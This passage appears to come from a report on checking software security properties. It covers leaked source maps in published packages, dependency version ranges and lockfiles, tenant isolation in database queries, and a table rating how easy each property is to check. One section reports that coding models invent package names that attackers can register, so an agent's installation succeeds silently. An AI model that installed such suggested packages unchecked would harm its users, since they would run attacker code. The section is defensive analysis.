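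The rule "no source maps in the published package" is short and easy to check, but the usual tools couldn't detect the violation. Analysers examine source code, and password and key scanners examine commits. The build created the source map afterwards, so it was in neither place.

The remedy is to check the package itself just before publication. Xie's tool VibeGuard looks for source maps, keys, missing exclusion lists and similar problems, and blocks publication if it finds serious ones. It was tested on eight small projects, seven of them with planted faults. It found every type of planted fault, raised two false alarms, and correctly blocked or allowed publication each time. Since Xie designed both the tool and the projects, these results show little about real packages, and the paper calls its detection rate an upper bound.

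A simpler protection is to list the files that belong in the package instead of those that don't. Any unexpected file the build produces then stays out by default. Configuration is often easier to analyse than code, as Zelkova's results on access policies show, but the team has to include it in its checks.

### Dependencies

Most programs rely on packages that tools such as npm (for JavaScript) and pip (for Python) download from public registries. A project can specify an exact version of a package or a range, such as "version 1.0 or anything newer". With a range, a new release of the package can change the program without a diff in the project's own code. Attackers published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, on the same day as the Claude Code leak. A project with a loose range could have installed one at its next build, and an incremental analyser triggered by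 diffs would not have run.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package, along with a fingerprint of its contents, so an update appears as a diff. But the diff may show only a new version number even when thousands of lines in the package have changed, so the lockfile makes the property only partly visible.

Coding agents add another problem, because language models sometimes invent package names. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name, and the code runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's suggestion. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models and checked the package names against the registries. The models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented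 name.

The experiment repeats one that Spracklen and colleagues ran on models from 2023 and 2024, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The best models have barely improved since then, but DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new test, did about as well as the commercial ones.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of every model. Attackers seem to have done this rarely so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had real packages about six months later, and at least one of those had contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during this time, but attackers don't seem to have used it much. People registered about 1% of the names both on and off the list, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. More worryingly, the models suggested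 at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

These rates are for answers to single questions. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right one. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent has no reason to stop.

Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the package names they invented already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages. Churilov doesn't count a name as invented if the package already existed, so the 3.6% to 5.0% figure excludes these wrong names.

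The more reliable rule is "use only packages on the approved list". It meets all four conditions, because a tool only has to compare two lists. A person or a specialised service has to judge each new package, but only once per version.

### Tenant isolation

The four conditions may look like fixed features of a property. Tenant isolation is a case that doesn't fit this picture. Many services keep the data of several customers, called tenants, in one database, and no tenant may see another's data. Suppose the document service now has companies as tenants, and the code contains hundreds of queries like these:

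```
find_docs(req, title):
    return db.run("SELECT * FROM docs WHERE tenant = ? AND title = ?",
                  req.tenant, title)

count_docs(req, title):
    return db.run("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM docs WHERE title = ?", title)
```

`count_docs` lacks the tenant condition, so Bob can find out whether a rival company has a document called "Merger plan". The rule is stated and visible, and a single run that uses another tenant's data proves a violation. The rule is difficult to check because the code that enforces it is spread throughout the program. An analyser could look for `tenant = ?` in every query, but some queries get their conditions from another function, and a few, such as the one for monthly billing, rightly cover all tenants.

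Now suppose the team moves all database access into one function, which adds the condition on the tenant to every query. The rule is now that no other code may call `db.run`, and a text search can check that. The requirement is the same, but the property has become local. Whether the conditions hold therefore depends on the program as well as the property, and a team can often make a hard property easy to check by reorganising the code.

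A cached page, a search index or a nightly job may still bypass the function. If tenants must learn nothing about each other, even a shared counter for document numbers is a leak, and checking the property requires comparing more than one run.

The table rates each property as it appears in a typical program, before anyone applies a remedy. Someone who hides a flaw on purpose can put it where one of the conditions fails, so clean results for the properties that are easy to check are weak evidence that the code has no deliberately hidden flaws.

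| Property | Stated | Local | Single-run | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only `load` may call `db.get` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No untrusted data reaches a sink | yes | with summaries | yes | with library models |
| Players earn their scores | no | once stated | yes | yes |
| Running time reveals no secret | yes | partly | no | no |
| No request can exhaust the server | partly | partly | yes | no |
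| No data races | yes | with summaries | yes | mostly |
| Permission still holds when the program acts on it | yes | no | yes | partly |
| The package contains only what it should | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Other people's packages do no harm | no | no | partly | no |
| Tenant isolation, with queries everywhere | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Tenant isolation, through one function | yes | yes | yes | yes |
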